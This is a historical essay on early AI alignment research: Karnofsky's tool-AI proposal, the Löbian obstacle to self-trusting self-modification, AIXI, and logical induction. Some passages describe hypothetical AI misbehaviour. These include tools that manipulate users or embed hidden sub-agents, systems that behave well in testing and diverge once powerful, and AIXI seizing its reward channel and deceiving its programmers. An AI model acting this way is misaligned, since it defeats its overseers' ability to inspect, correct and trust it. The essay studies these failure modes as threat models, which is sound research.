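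Fox and Sotala described the institute's plan as first developing the perfect theory, then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They had few objections to the theoretical work, since almost nobody else was doing it, but they saw no reason to expect the institute to build AGI first.

Fox and Sotala argued that a team willing to use any method that works will beat a team that has to prove everything. People at the institute had told them that the opposite might be true, because safety has to be part of the basic design. The theory of safety would then also be a theory of how to build intelligence, and rivals without it would be stuck with bad designs. Fox and Sotala replied that even a complete theory would leave most of the engineering undone. They compared it to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which researchers had turned only into toy programs.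 The institute's program would need shortcuts too, and each one would take it further from the design the proof covered. The proof might also be wrong. They concluded that even a "provably" Friendly AI would need the same imperfect safety measures as any other AI, so somebody ought to be developing them.

They granted that if the first AGI was certain to improve itself explosively, a safe design would be worth pursuing however slim its chances, because nothing else would work. But they did not think anyone could be certain of that. They thought someone who feels 99% sure of such a thing should usually be about 70% sure. If progress was slower, early AGIs might help people work out how to make later ones safe.

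Fox and Sotala illustrated the choice with a comparison. One strategy has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Another has a 40% chance of achieving a safety measure that works 40% of the time. The chances of a good outcome are

0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10 and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16,

so the imperfect strategy is better.

Yudkowsky replied that the second 40% was an illusion. He had seen many schemes that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working, and he judged the real chance to be zero. He argued that someone content with 40% will never think about the problem in enough detail to find the flaw in their scheme. He advised people to pick one small part of the problem and solve it in a way that let them know they had solved it.

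The imperfect strategy is better only if its safety measure works more than 25% of the time, because 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. The dispute is therefore about whether the measure's success rate is above 25% or close to zero. Yudkowsky's evidence was his record of finding faults in other people's ideas. That is a reason to distrust a hopeful guess, but it doesn't show that every imperfect measure would fail. The 10% is also a guess, and Karnofsky would have put it lower.

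Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in terms of a race. He saw a problem that needed solving and tried to direct resources towards it. In October, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could build AGI first. He had already said that the fastest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning and narrower programs, and nothing like what MIRI would build.

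### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky thought there was a safer kind of AGI that needed no theory of Friendliness. He called it a *tool*. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has. It then displays that action, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An *agent* performs the same calculation and then carries out the action itself.

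Since nearly all software can run as a tool, Karnofsky expected that AGI could too. People could use such a tool to test a goal safely before giving it to an agent. The tool might also help them solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make the institute's earlier work unnecessary.

He answered some likely objections in advance. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend gathering the data instead of doing so itself. If it improved itself, it could stop after a set number of rounds and hand over a new tool. Someone might still build an agent to seize power, but he argued that a person that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory, so the remedy was security.

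In his reply later that year, Yudkowsky focused on the step where the tool displays its answer. A full explanation of why Deep Blue chose a move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user couldn't verify by reading it that the protein would fold as promised. The programmers could require the tool to choose explanations that people understand. But then it would be choosing what to show based on the effect on a person's mind, and a program that is very good at this might produce effects that nobody wanted.

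In 2013 Yudkowsky gave the visitors a more sinister example. People ask a tool to write software for a laboratory that will cure malaria. The software includes a small AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", that pursues the same goal by its own methods. The AI is disclosed in the tool's explanation, but the explanation is long and people want the cure. Amodei objected that the small AI's effects on the world would show up if the tool printed its predictions. Yudkowsky thought this could work, unless someone had limited the tool's predictions to one year because that seemed safer.

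Amodei also suggested wiping the tool's memory between steps so that it couldn't carry out a long scheme. Yudkowsky replied that a tool that designs a wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the plane to fit must be able to work out the same plan again. If that plan included manipulating people, the tool would work out that part again too.

Yudkowsky also disagreed that tools would make his kind of work unnecessary. He argued that a tool, like an agent, would need a model of the world and a way of searching for plans, and that it would take the same specialists to see how these could go wrong. He also rejected the idea that software naturally waits for permission, since a car's stability control acts without asking the driver. He thought an AI that answers questions and has no goals at all might be possible, but that it would take 50 years longer than a Friendly AI. He expected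 people to build advanced AI with help from earlier AIs, and he didn't see how an AI without goals could help to design anything.

Much of this depends on whether people can read an AI's reasoning. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. He wasn't hopeful, because researchers usually got something working before they tried to understand it. He did think the fashion for mysterious neural networks had passed, and said they had "lost", but Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

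### Why MIRI would not just advise others

Karnofsky opened the October meeting by asking what MIRI was doing and why. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and he didn't expect that to change, so the mission was "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. The project didn't have to be in MIRI's basement, he said, but it would have to take safety far more seriously than any existing project did, from the beginning. He didn't know how to turn a powerful system assembled from arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI.

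Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, saying that engineers who need guarantees about a program's behavior choose a different architecture from engineers who only want it to work. Steinhardt thought there was more of a sliding scale, in which the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a system. According to the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published after the meeting, he also thought logic-based methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI, whereas statistical methods could be very robust.

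Yudkowsky trusted statistics within limits. If a thousand items drawn from a barrel are all good, the next item from that barrel will very probably be good too. But an AI's behaviour after it becomes superintelligent is a draw from a different barrel. In a new version of his smiley-face example, the AI makes people happy for 10,000 trials, because it has no other way to get smiles, and only then becomes powerful enough to make the faces directly. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible, since such an AI would need a detailed understanding of people and yet have an absurdly crude goal. Yudkowsky said that the AI would understand the difference between happy people and smiley faces perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal because they had looked only at its behaviour.

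Karnofsky's main complaint was that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He wanted it to become a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said this would appeal to him more if he could imagine everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that 90% of a Friendly AI was a very carefully built AI. If MIRI published how to build one, a less careful team could leave out the other 10%. This was a reason to keep some results within a trusted group, but secrecy made it harder to recruit the many academics Karnofsky thought essential.

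They also disagreed about whether governments would step in. Karnofsky said that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready for it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. Bill Hibbard had already complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that Yudkowsky's proposals discounted the politics of the years before superintelligence.

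### The turn to mathematics

By then MIRI had reorganised itself around proof. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) said that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence would probably be the most significant event in human history, and that MIRI "exists to help ensure that this event has a positive impact". It had handed its rationality training to a new organisation and its annual conference to Singularity University. It planned to do less public outreach, which institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do with more prestige, and to put most of its effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that this had been the goal for roughly a decade.

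MIRI divided the open questions into maths problems, which people could state clearly, and philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could. It hoped to turn the philosophy problems into maths problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done for information. For 2013 it chose to work on the maths problems, partly because outsiders would work on them too, since a mathematician can enjoy a well-stated problem without caring about superintelligence. When MIRI posted a draft of an early result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

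That result came from a four-person workshop in November 2012, which produced a new way for a logical system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. MIRI planned more workshops in 2013, at about $5,000 each, as a cheap way to find out which people and formats produced good research. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it published roughly as much Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI planned still less outreach and more technical work.

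Choosing problems that people could state clearly did not necessarily mean choosing the most important ones. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn a goal it didn't start with. Yudkowsky could list other questions of that sort, but none as precise as the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in getting an AI to trust the proofs of its own successor. He told the visitors that this might not be an obstacle to real AI. He valued it because it was a well-defined example of something nobody yet knew how to do, and because other people could start working on it.

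## 2013–2015: Can a machine prove that its rewritten self is safe?

When MIRI turned to mathematics, a design already existed for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the rewards it should collect and whatever its makers know about its environment. It tries possible rewrites until it proves that making one of them now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher.

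If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal. He acknowledged that the machine must pass over any improvement whose benefit it can't prove for lack of axioms, time or memory, but he didn't think this should worry anyone, since people couldn't do much about such improvements either.

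But MIRI's researchers found a reason to think that the machine might have to pass over even rewrites that are obviously safe.

### Löb's theorem

A proof system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. The best known is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all of mathematics. Since a proof is a finite list of steps that a computer can check, "there is a proof of P" is itself a mathematical statement. A system such as ZFC can therefore prove statements about what it can prove.

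One proof system *trusts* another about a statement P if it proves "if the other system proves P, then P is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, can't trust itself about every statement, even though the people who use it believe what it proves. A system that proves "if this system proves P, then P is true" can already prove P, so, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

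The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If the system can prove S, then P." Suppose the system has already proved "if the system can prove P, then P". It can then reason as follows.

1. If there is a proof of S, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove "the system can prove S". Combining this with S gives P. So if the system can prove S, it can prove P.
2. By assumption, if the system can prove P, then P is true. So if the system can prove S, then P is true.
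3. But that is exactly what S states, so the system has just proved S.
4. The system can check this proof too, so it knows that it can prove S. By step 2, P is true.

P can be any sentence, including "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "this system can't prove 0 = 1", which is a claim that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about itself also proves 0 = 1. This case is Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

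### Why the agent can't approve its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied the theorem to an AI that rewrites itself. They called an agent *tiling* if it will approve building agents very like itself, with the same goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They had refined the work at MIRI's workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, and Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano worked with them at the first.

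*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a model of an agent that has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component may suggest a different action, but it must supply a proof that this action has at least as much expected value as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if a checker finds the proof valid, and otherwise takes the default. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the agent's choice has at least as much expected value as the default, no matter how the component comes up with its suggestions.

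Now the component suggests a rewrite. The new agent will have the same default, checker and proof system, and differ only in having a faster clever component. A person would approve this at once. The successor will take either the default action or one it has proved to be at least as good, so it can't do worse than the default.

That argument infers from the successor's proof of a statement that the statement is true. The agent has to make the same inference inside its own proof system, so it must prove, for every possible action, that if the successor's system proves the action is at least as good as the default, then it is. But the successor uses the same system, so by Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove these statements could also prove that every action, even destroying the laboratory, is at least as good as the default of doing nothing. A sound system can't prove this false claim,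 so the agent can't approve the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

The agent could avoid it by predicting everything the successor will do and checking each action, but if it could do that, it would have little use for a successor. An agent therefore has to trust a cleverer successor on general grounds, without predicting its particular choices. This is called the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Fallenstein and Soares used the term "Vingean reflection", also the title of their paper, for the wider problem of reasoning reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent. They argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected value, doesn't respect the principle. Agents that rely on proofs do, which is one reason MIRI kept studying them.

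Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a second one, according to Fallenstein and Soares. A Gödel machine has to prove that rewriting itself is better than staying as it is, but it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so a machine that stayed as it was might choose a bad plan, or happen upon the best possible one, on the basis of a worthless proof. Since the machine can't rule out the second possibility, it can't show that any rewrite is strictly better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds for any rewrite the machine can prove useful, but there may be very few of these.

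### The button that nobody presses

Adding self-trust as an axiom doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the system inconsistent. It also leads to bad decisions, which are easy to understand without knowing any logic.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have proved that it will press it later. Either way it will press the button, so it decides to wait. At the next step it reasons the same way, and it never presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*.

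An agent that reasons in ZFC can't trust its later self, so it can't prove that waiting to press the button is acceptable. If its default is to press the button, it does so. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from putting off the press forever, and any fix that removes the obstacle must still prevent this mistake.

The paradox depends on the agent not caring when the button is pressed. If each step of delay reduced the value of pressing it by 1%, waiting could be worth at most 99% of pressing it now, and the agent could not soundly prove that waiting was just as good. But some goals have no natural deadline, and a designer might not notice that a goal lacked one.

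### Seven rewrites, or an endless supply

The simplest repair uses a different proof system for each generation. The weakest, *T*₀, is ZFC. Each later system, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, is the one before it plus an axiom that whatever the earlier system proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can therefore approve a successor that uses *T*₆, and that successor can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses *T*₀, which has no such axiom, so it can't approve another rewrite by the same argument.

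An agent could start at a very high level, such as *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation considering support for MIRI, suggested in 2016 that enough levels would allow any finite number of rewrites. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that this helps "in a sense", but replied that MIRI wasn't planning to run such agents. It wanted to understand why the best available models of reasoning fail when they are applied to themselves. That is a fair reason to study the problem, but the reviewer's suggestion still looks adequate as engineering for an agent that needs a known number of rewrites. Its drawback is that each agent has a weaker proof system than its parent. In this model, even leaving the code unchanged counts as a rewrite into an identical agent, so it also uses up a level.

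Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, found an infinite sequence of systems that runs the other way, in which each system trusts the next one up, so an AI could keep rewriting itself indefinitely. Each system trusts the next only on claims that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check each moment separately. This includes "At no time does the AI destroy the world", if a computer could simulate the world, but not "The agent will press the button some day", because no amount of waiting would refute it.

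Another repair, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the fixed number of levels with a variable. The agent requires a proof that, for every number *n*, a successor with *n* levels of trust will be safe through *n* further updates. Each update uses up one level but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the successor can require a proof of exactly the same form, and so can its own successor. The method relies on an assumption, made at the start, that every number of levels is available, which no agent in the chain can prove.

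*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a more modest way around the obstacle, in which the original agent keeps control of its actions and treats the successor's conclusions as advice. In practice, this could mean forbidding the machine from rewriting certain parts of its code. That gives up much of the purpose of self-improvement, because the part that chooses actions never improves.

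The workshop result of November 2012, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, used probabilities in place of proofs. The difficulty appears in the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50%". If a system gave it 49% and could determine that figure exactly, it could deduce that the sentence was true and should give it 100%. If it gave it 51%, it could deduce that the sentence was false and should give it 0%. The only stable answer is exactly 50%, and even then the system must not be able to determine that the figure is exact, or it could again deduce that the sentence was false. The four researchers showed that a system can determine its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, as long as it cannot determine them exactly.

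This avoids the contradiction, but Fallenstein later showed that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form. Such an agent trusts its later self enough to keep putting off pressing the button. The result suggests that replacing certainty with probability is not enough alone to escape these problems.

MIRI also looked for environments in which tiling would work. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Soares proved that certain proof-based agents can tile in an environment described by a causal graph (a diagram of what influences what) if the graph has a particular structure. The agent must be able to prove some basic facts about its environment, which a real AI could seldom do.

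### A logic that contains a copy of itself

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) turned some of this theory into working software in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. They used HOL4, a *proof assistant*: a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. Its logic, HOL, is rich enough to describe itself, and Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge had already worked with others on a copy of HOL inside HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar called the copy *inner* HOL and the surrounding logic *outer* HOL.

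Their program takes a statement P and produces a theorem in outer HOL that if inner HOL can prove P, then P is true. An earlier theorem showed that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every *model*, meaning every collection of mathematical objects that satisfies its axioms. This isn't enough to show that P itself is true, because a term in P, such as "number", might refer to different objects in the model. The program therefore builds a model in which each term in P corresponds to the same term in outer HOL, and proves that they match. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof.

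Löb's theorem still applies, so outer HOL has to make an assumption that inner HOL doesn't, namely that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't prove that such a cardinal exists, but set theorists often assume it does.

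Fallenstein and Kumar considered an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The problem is manageable if updates are not allowed to change the proof checker. People then have to establish only once that the checker is sound and its logic trustworthy. Each update needs a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement.

Proving safety is harder when an update may also change the checker. For this case, the researchers used a version of parametric polymorphism. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, will behave safely for *t* updates. Before installing *v*, the system requires a proof that, for every *t*, if there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(*t*, *v*). With one more cardinal, outer HOL can prove from the existence of this proof that Safe(*t*, *v*) is true. The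 current version is then safe for *t* + 1 updates, and *v* can use the same rule for its own successors. At the top level, people have to assume that, for every finite number, there are that many nested inaccessible cardinals. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a larger infinity that set theorists study, would imply this.

So a computer can carry out this kind of reasoning if it is given extra assumptions, which mathematicians already know and discuss. But nobody had built the operating system. An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that the work had no case study and apparently no runnable checker for proofs inside HOL, which a program that replaces itself would need. The reviewer also warned that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. Soares agreed. He reported that Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which was "slow going" because HOL itself needed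 further development. Soares wanted to encourage researchers in program verification to develop tools for systems that change themselves, not to build AI out of theorem provers.

The theorem prover Milawa could already replace its own checker. It required a proof that the old checker could also have proved anything the new one accepted. This works without large cardinals because it doesn't require a proof that the checker's conclusions are true. The new checker can find proofs faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

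### What came of the original problem

Nate Soares reported in 2018 that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and said he wasn't spending much time writing papers. He doesn't seem to have published it, so outsiders can't tell what the solution assumed or whether it avoided the procrastination paradox.

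Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, found that the obstacle is not limited to AI that rewrites itself. Game theorists and philosophers commonly use a logic in which whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. If the agent can also reason about sentences that refer to themselves, the steps of Löb's proof apply and the agent "knows" every statement, true or false. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid this.

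*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose by expected value, for which Löb's theorem is no obstacle. These agents follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses one plan covering every situation. If its rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, then any plan that includes rewriting itself is worth the same as another plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer the rewrite.

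This is a proof of tiling, but Demski and colleagues found it unsatisfying. An agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self, so the result does not address the Vingean principle. They therefore turned to an agent that makes one choice at a time, but such an agent can have a reason to rewrite itself. In their example, the agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose it is 80% sure that its other self picks red. Red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it picks red. If it reasons the same way both times, it gets $5, but it would have got $10 if it had rewritten itself to pick green both times.

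To prove tiling for this agent, they had to assume that it never falls into such traps. They called this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then looked for weaker ones. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches. In *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for people to join the project, Demski mentioned a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. He wrote that he could imagine solving that whole area without learning much about when people should trust an AI.

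At least one person was also still working on the version with proofs in 2025. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a forum post, starts with a program that accepts successors it can prove safe but can't prove itself safe, and restores its self-trust "with a tweak". Its author linked to someone who had made the point 13 years earlier, and asked readers for references. The literature is small for a problem that MIRI once put near the centre of its research.

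### Without proofs

Soares himself wrote in 2016 that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". An agent that doesn't need a proof before acting can't be stopped by failing to find one, which raises the question of how much of the problem remains.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs would add little even for an agent that used them, because any proof about the environment rests on assumed probabilities and so is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. But MIRI wanted proofs mainly about the AI's own code. Fallenstein and Soares expected a self-improving AI to use logic where it needed very high confidence in some property of its successor's program.

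Christiano, who had helped with the early results, made a broader argument in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital. Suppose an AI shares our values and estimates things as well as people do. When it considers building a successor, it has to estimate how good the world would be with that successor in it. It can do this the way it makes any other estimate, without an axiom of self-trust. People have no such axiom either, and trust their judgement as far as experience has shown it to be reliable, changing their minds when they learn something new.

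Christiano also doubted that success would require near-certainty. He thought in terms of tens of changes rather than billions, because ten improvements of 30% each make an AI almost fourteen times as efficient, and by then the earlier work is obsolete. This makes the argument from accumulating risk much weaker. With 30 changes, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per change comes to about 3% in total, and testers could support the 1 in 1,000 figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure. Earlier versions could also monitor their successors. But the trials would have to resemble the conditions that the new system will meet, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would. Christiano's argument also assumes an AI that already shares our values, so at most it shows that such an AI could keep them.

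*Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives some technical support to his view of self-trust. It considers a system that makes rough estimates from arguments and revises them when it meets better ones. If the system learns that a good argument exists for some number being large, it could reasonably raise its estimate before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, because the system can still change its mind.

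One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers agreed with Christiano, and another expected real agents to reason by rules of thumb, so that the logical problem would hardly matter. Soares accepted much of this. He thought sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, since people mostly manage to trust themselves. But he replied that a rule of thumb approximates some method of reasoning, and if that method doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. His best evidence is the procrastination paradox, which still arises when probabilities replace proofs. It shows that a system without proofs can trust itself too much, but not that a learned system would do so in practice, and nobody in this debate had an example of one that did.

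A machine may also distrust its successor because the successor might have different goals, which a proof that its logic is consistent would not rule out. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that people's familiar reasons to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI that is considering creating one, even by improving itself. Salib concludes that such an AI would probably avoid self-improvement, unless it failed to recognise the danger or had solved the problem of giving its successor the right goals.

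By 2016, Soares agreed with the other side that people were unlikely, by default, to understand the reasoning of the first AIs smarter than themselves. He thought the two sides still disagreed about how hard it would be to make such an AI safe without that understanding, and about how much basic research could still change which kind of AI came first.

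## 2014–2017: The theory of reasoning and goals that was still missing

The Löbian obstacle was one of several unsolved problems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's first research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein listed what someone designing a safe AGI from first principles would need to know but did not yet know.

Soares and Fallenstein took their model from computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a machine follows necessarily from the last, while no move follows necessarily from a position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method, which was to follow every possible sequence of moves and replies to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best first move. No computer can search all of these sequences, but programmers can use Shannon's description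 to know what a practical method should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. They thought that a technology this dangerous should not be built until the theory was in place.

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed a supporting paper for each of six problems:

| Problem | What nobody could state precisely |
|---|---|
| World models | How to learn about a world that contains the learner |
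| Decision theory | What would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do |
| Logical uncertainty | How far to believe a mathematical claim before checking it |
| Vingean reflection | How to trust a cleverer successor |
| Corrigibility | How to build an agent that lets people correct it |
| Value learning | How to learn what people want from examples that leave most cases out |

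Soares and Fallenstein left out formal verification, because plenty of other people were already working on it.

### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its own world

In 2000 Marcus Hutter had described an ideal agent called AIXI, which can learn to act in any environment that a computer could simulate. AIXI chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing these responses, and discards the ones that have already made a wrong prediction. It then chooses the plan with the highest value of

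the sum, over all remaining programs *q*, of 2^(−length of *q* in bits) × (total reward that *q* predicts for the plan).

The weights favour simple explanations. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much.

Nobody can run AIXI, because it considers every possible program. There are infinitely many, some never finish, and no general method can identify which. A cut-down version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a certain length and running time. But there are more than 10^300 programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text.

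AIXI's other flaw, which a faster computer would not fix, is that it can't represent itself as part of the world. It sends actions to an environment and receives observations back, and it models only that environment. It can learn about computers, but it can't represent the fact that one of them is running it. Each of its hypotheses is a program that a computer could run, and AIXI is not such a program, so no hypothesis contains AIXI. A real AI would be a small part of the world it reasons about. MIRI came to call the study of such reasoners *embedded agency*. According to Nate Soares, they have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against each other.

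AIXI also pursues the reward signal rather than what its makers meant to reward. If people reward it for curing patients, its best plan may be to take control of the device that sends the reward. Soares and Fallenstein argued that punishing such attempts would only encourage it to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

Being part of the world also makes it harder to define a good decision. A computer program with a fixed input will take exactly one action, so to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it did things that it won't do. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The usual method holds the copy's choice fixed and so leads to betrayal, although the two will always choose alike. In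 2014 Mihály Bárász and others at MIRI wrote programs that could read each other's code. Each cooperated if it could prove that the other would too, and some could not be exploited. But there was still no general rule for working out what else would be different if a program's output were different.

### Putting a price on a digit of pi

Probability theory can handle uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, but not about the 87,653rd digit of pi, which anyone could work out by calculation alone. Its rules require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and in formal logic every statement implies every true statement. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

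In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced this ideal with one that allows for limited time. They pictured a stock market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner announces its prices, which are its probabilities, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

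A trader has a net worth for each day and each way of marking statements true or false that fits what the theorem prover has shown by that day. The trader *exploits* the market if these net worths have a lower limit but no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5. By day 1,000 it has made $500, and its potential profit has no limit, so the reasoner fails the test. A trader can also profit from statements it doesn't understand. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents, buying both costs 90 cents and pays $1.

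Now suppose that each day the reasoner must price a new claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the digits are too far out for it or any trader to calculate in time. It charges 15 cents a share. A trader sells shares in these claims, limiting how many are unsettled at once so that it never risks much. If a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, the trader collects $15 for every hundred shares and pays out about $10. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying shares instead. So the prices of new claims must approach 10 cents. Once the theorem prover settles a claim, its price moves towards $1 if the claim is true and $0 if it is false.

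Garrabrant and colleagues proved this for any sequence of claims in which no strategy available to the traders can pick out a group that is true unusually often or unusually rarely. They assumed, but did not prove, that claims about sufficiently distant digits of pi meet this condition.

They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day *n* it does the following:

1. Take the first *n* traders from a list of all the efficiently computable ones.
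2. Copy each trader once for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*).
4. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars that day, whichever statements are true.

Such prices always exist because a trader has to change its orders gradually as prices change. If prices are adjusted by raising the price of whatever the large trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that, over all time, the large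 trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. This means no single trader can exploit the market. If one could, the large trader could too, because the other copies' weighted losses never exceed $2.

The same condition deals with self-referring statements of the kind studied at the 2012 workshop, such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents", because with gradual trading there is always a price at which traders neither buy nor sell. In the long run, a logical inductor also comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it gives that statement a probability of at least 95% now. This kind of trust had been very hard to achieve in agents that relied on proofs.

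The method is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues gave no running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, but they called it "abysmal". To check one set of prices for 100 statements, the algorithm as they wrote it may have to consider about 10^30 combinations of true and false. They also proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of $1, because such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible in general. The guarantees concern only the long run, so a logical inductor could give absurd prices to statements about the digits of pi for a billion days and still meet the criterion.

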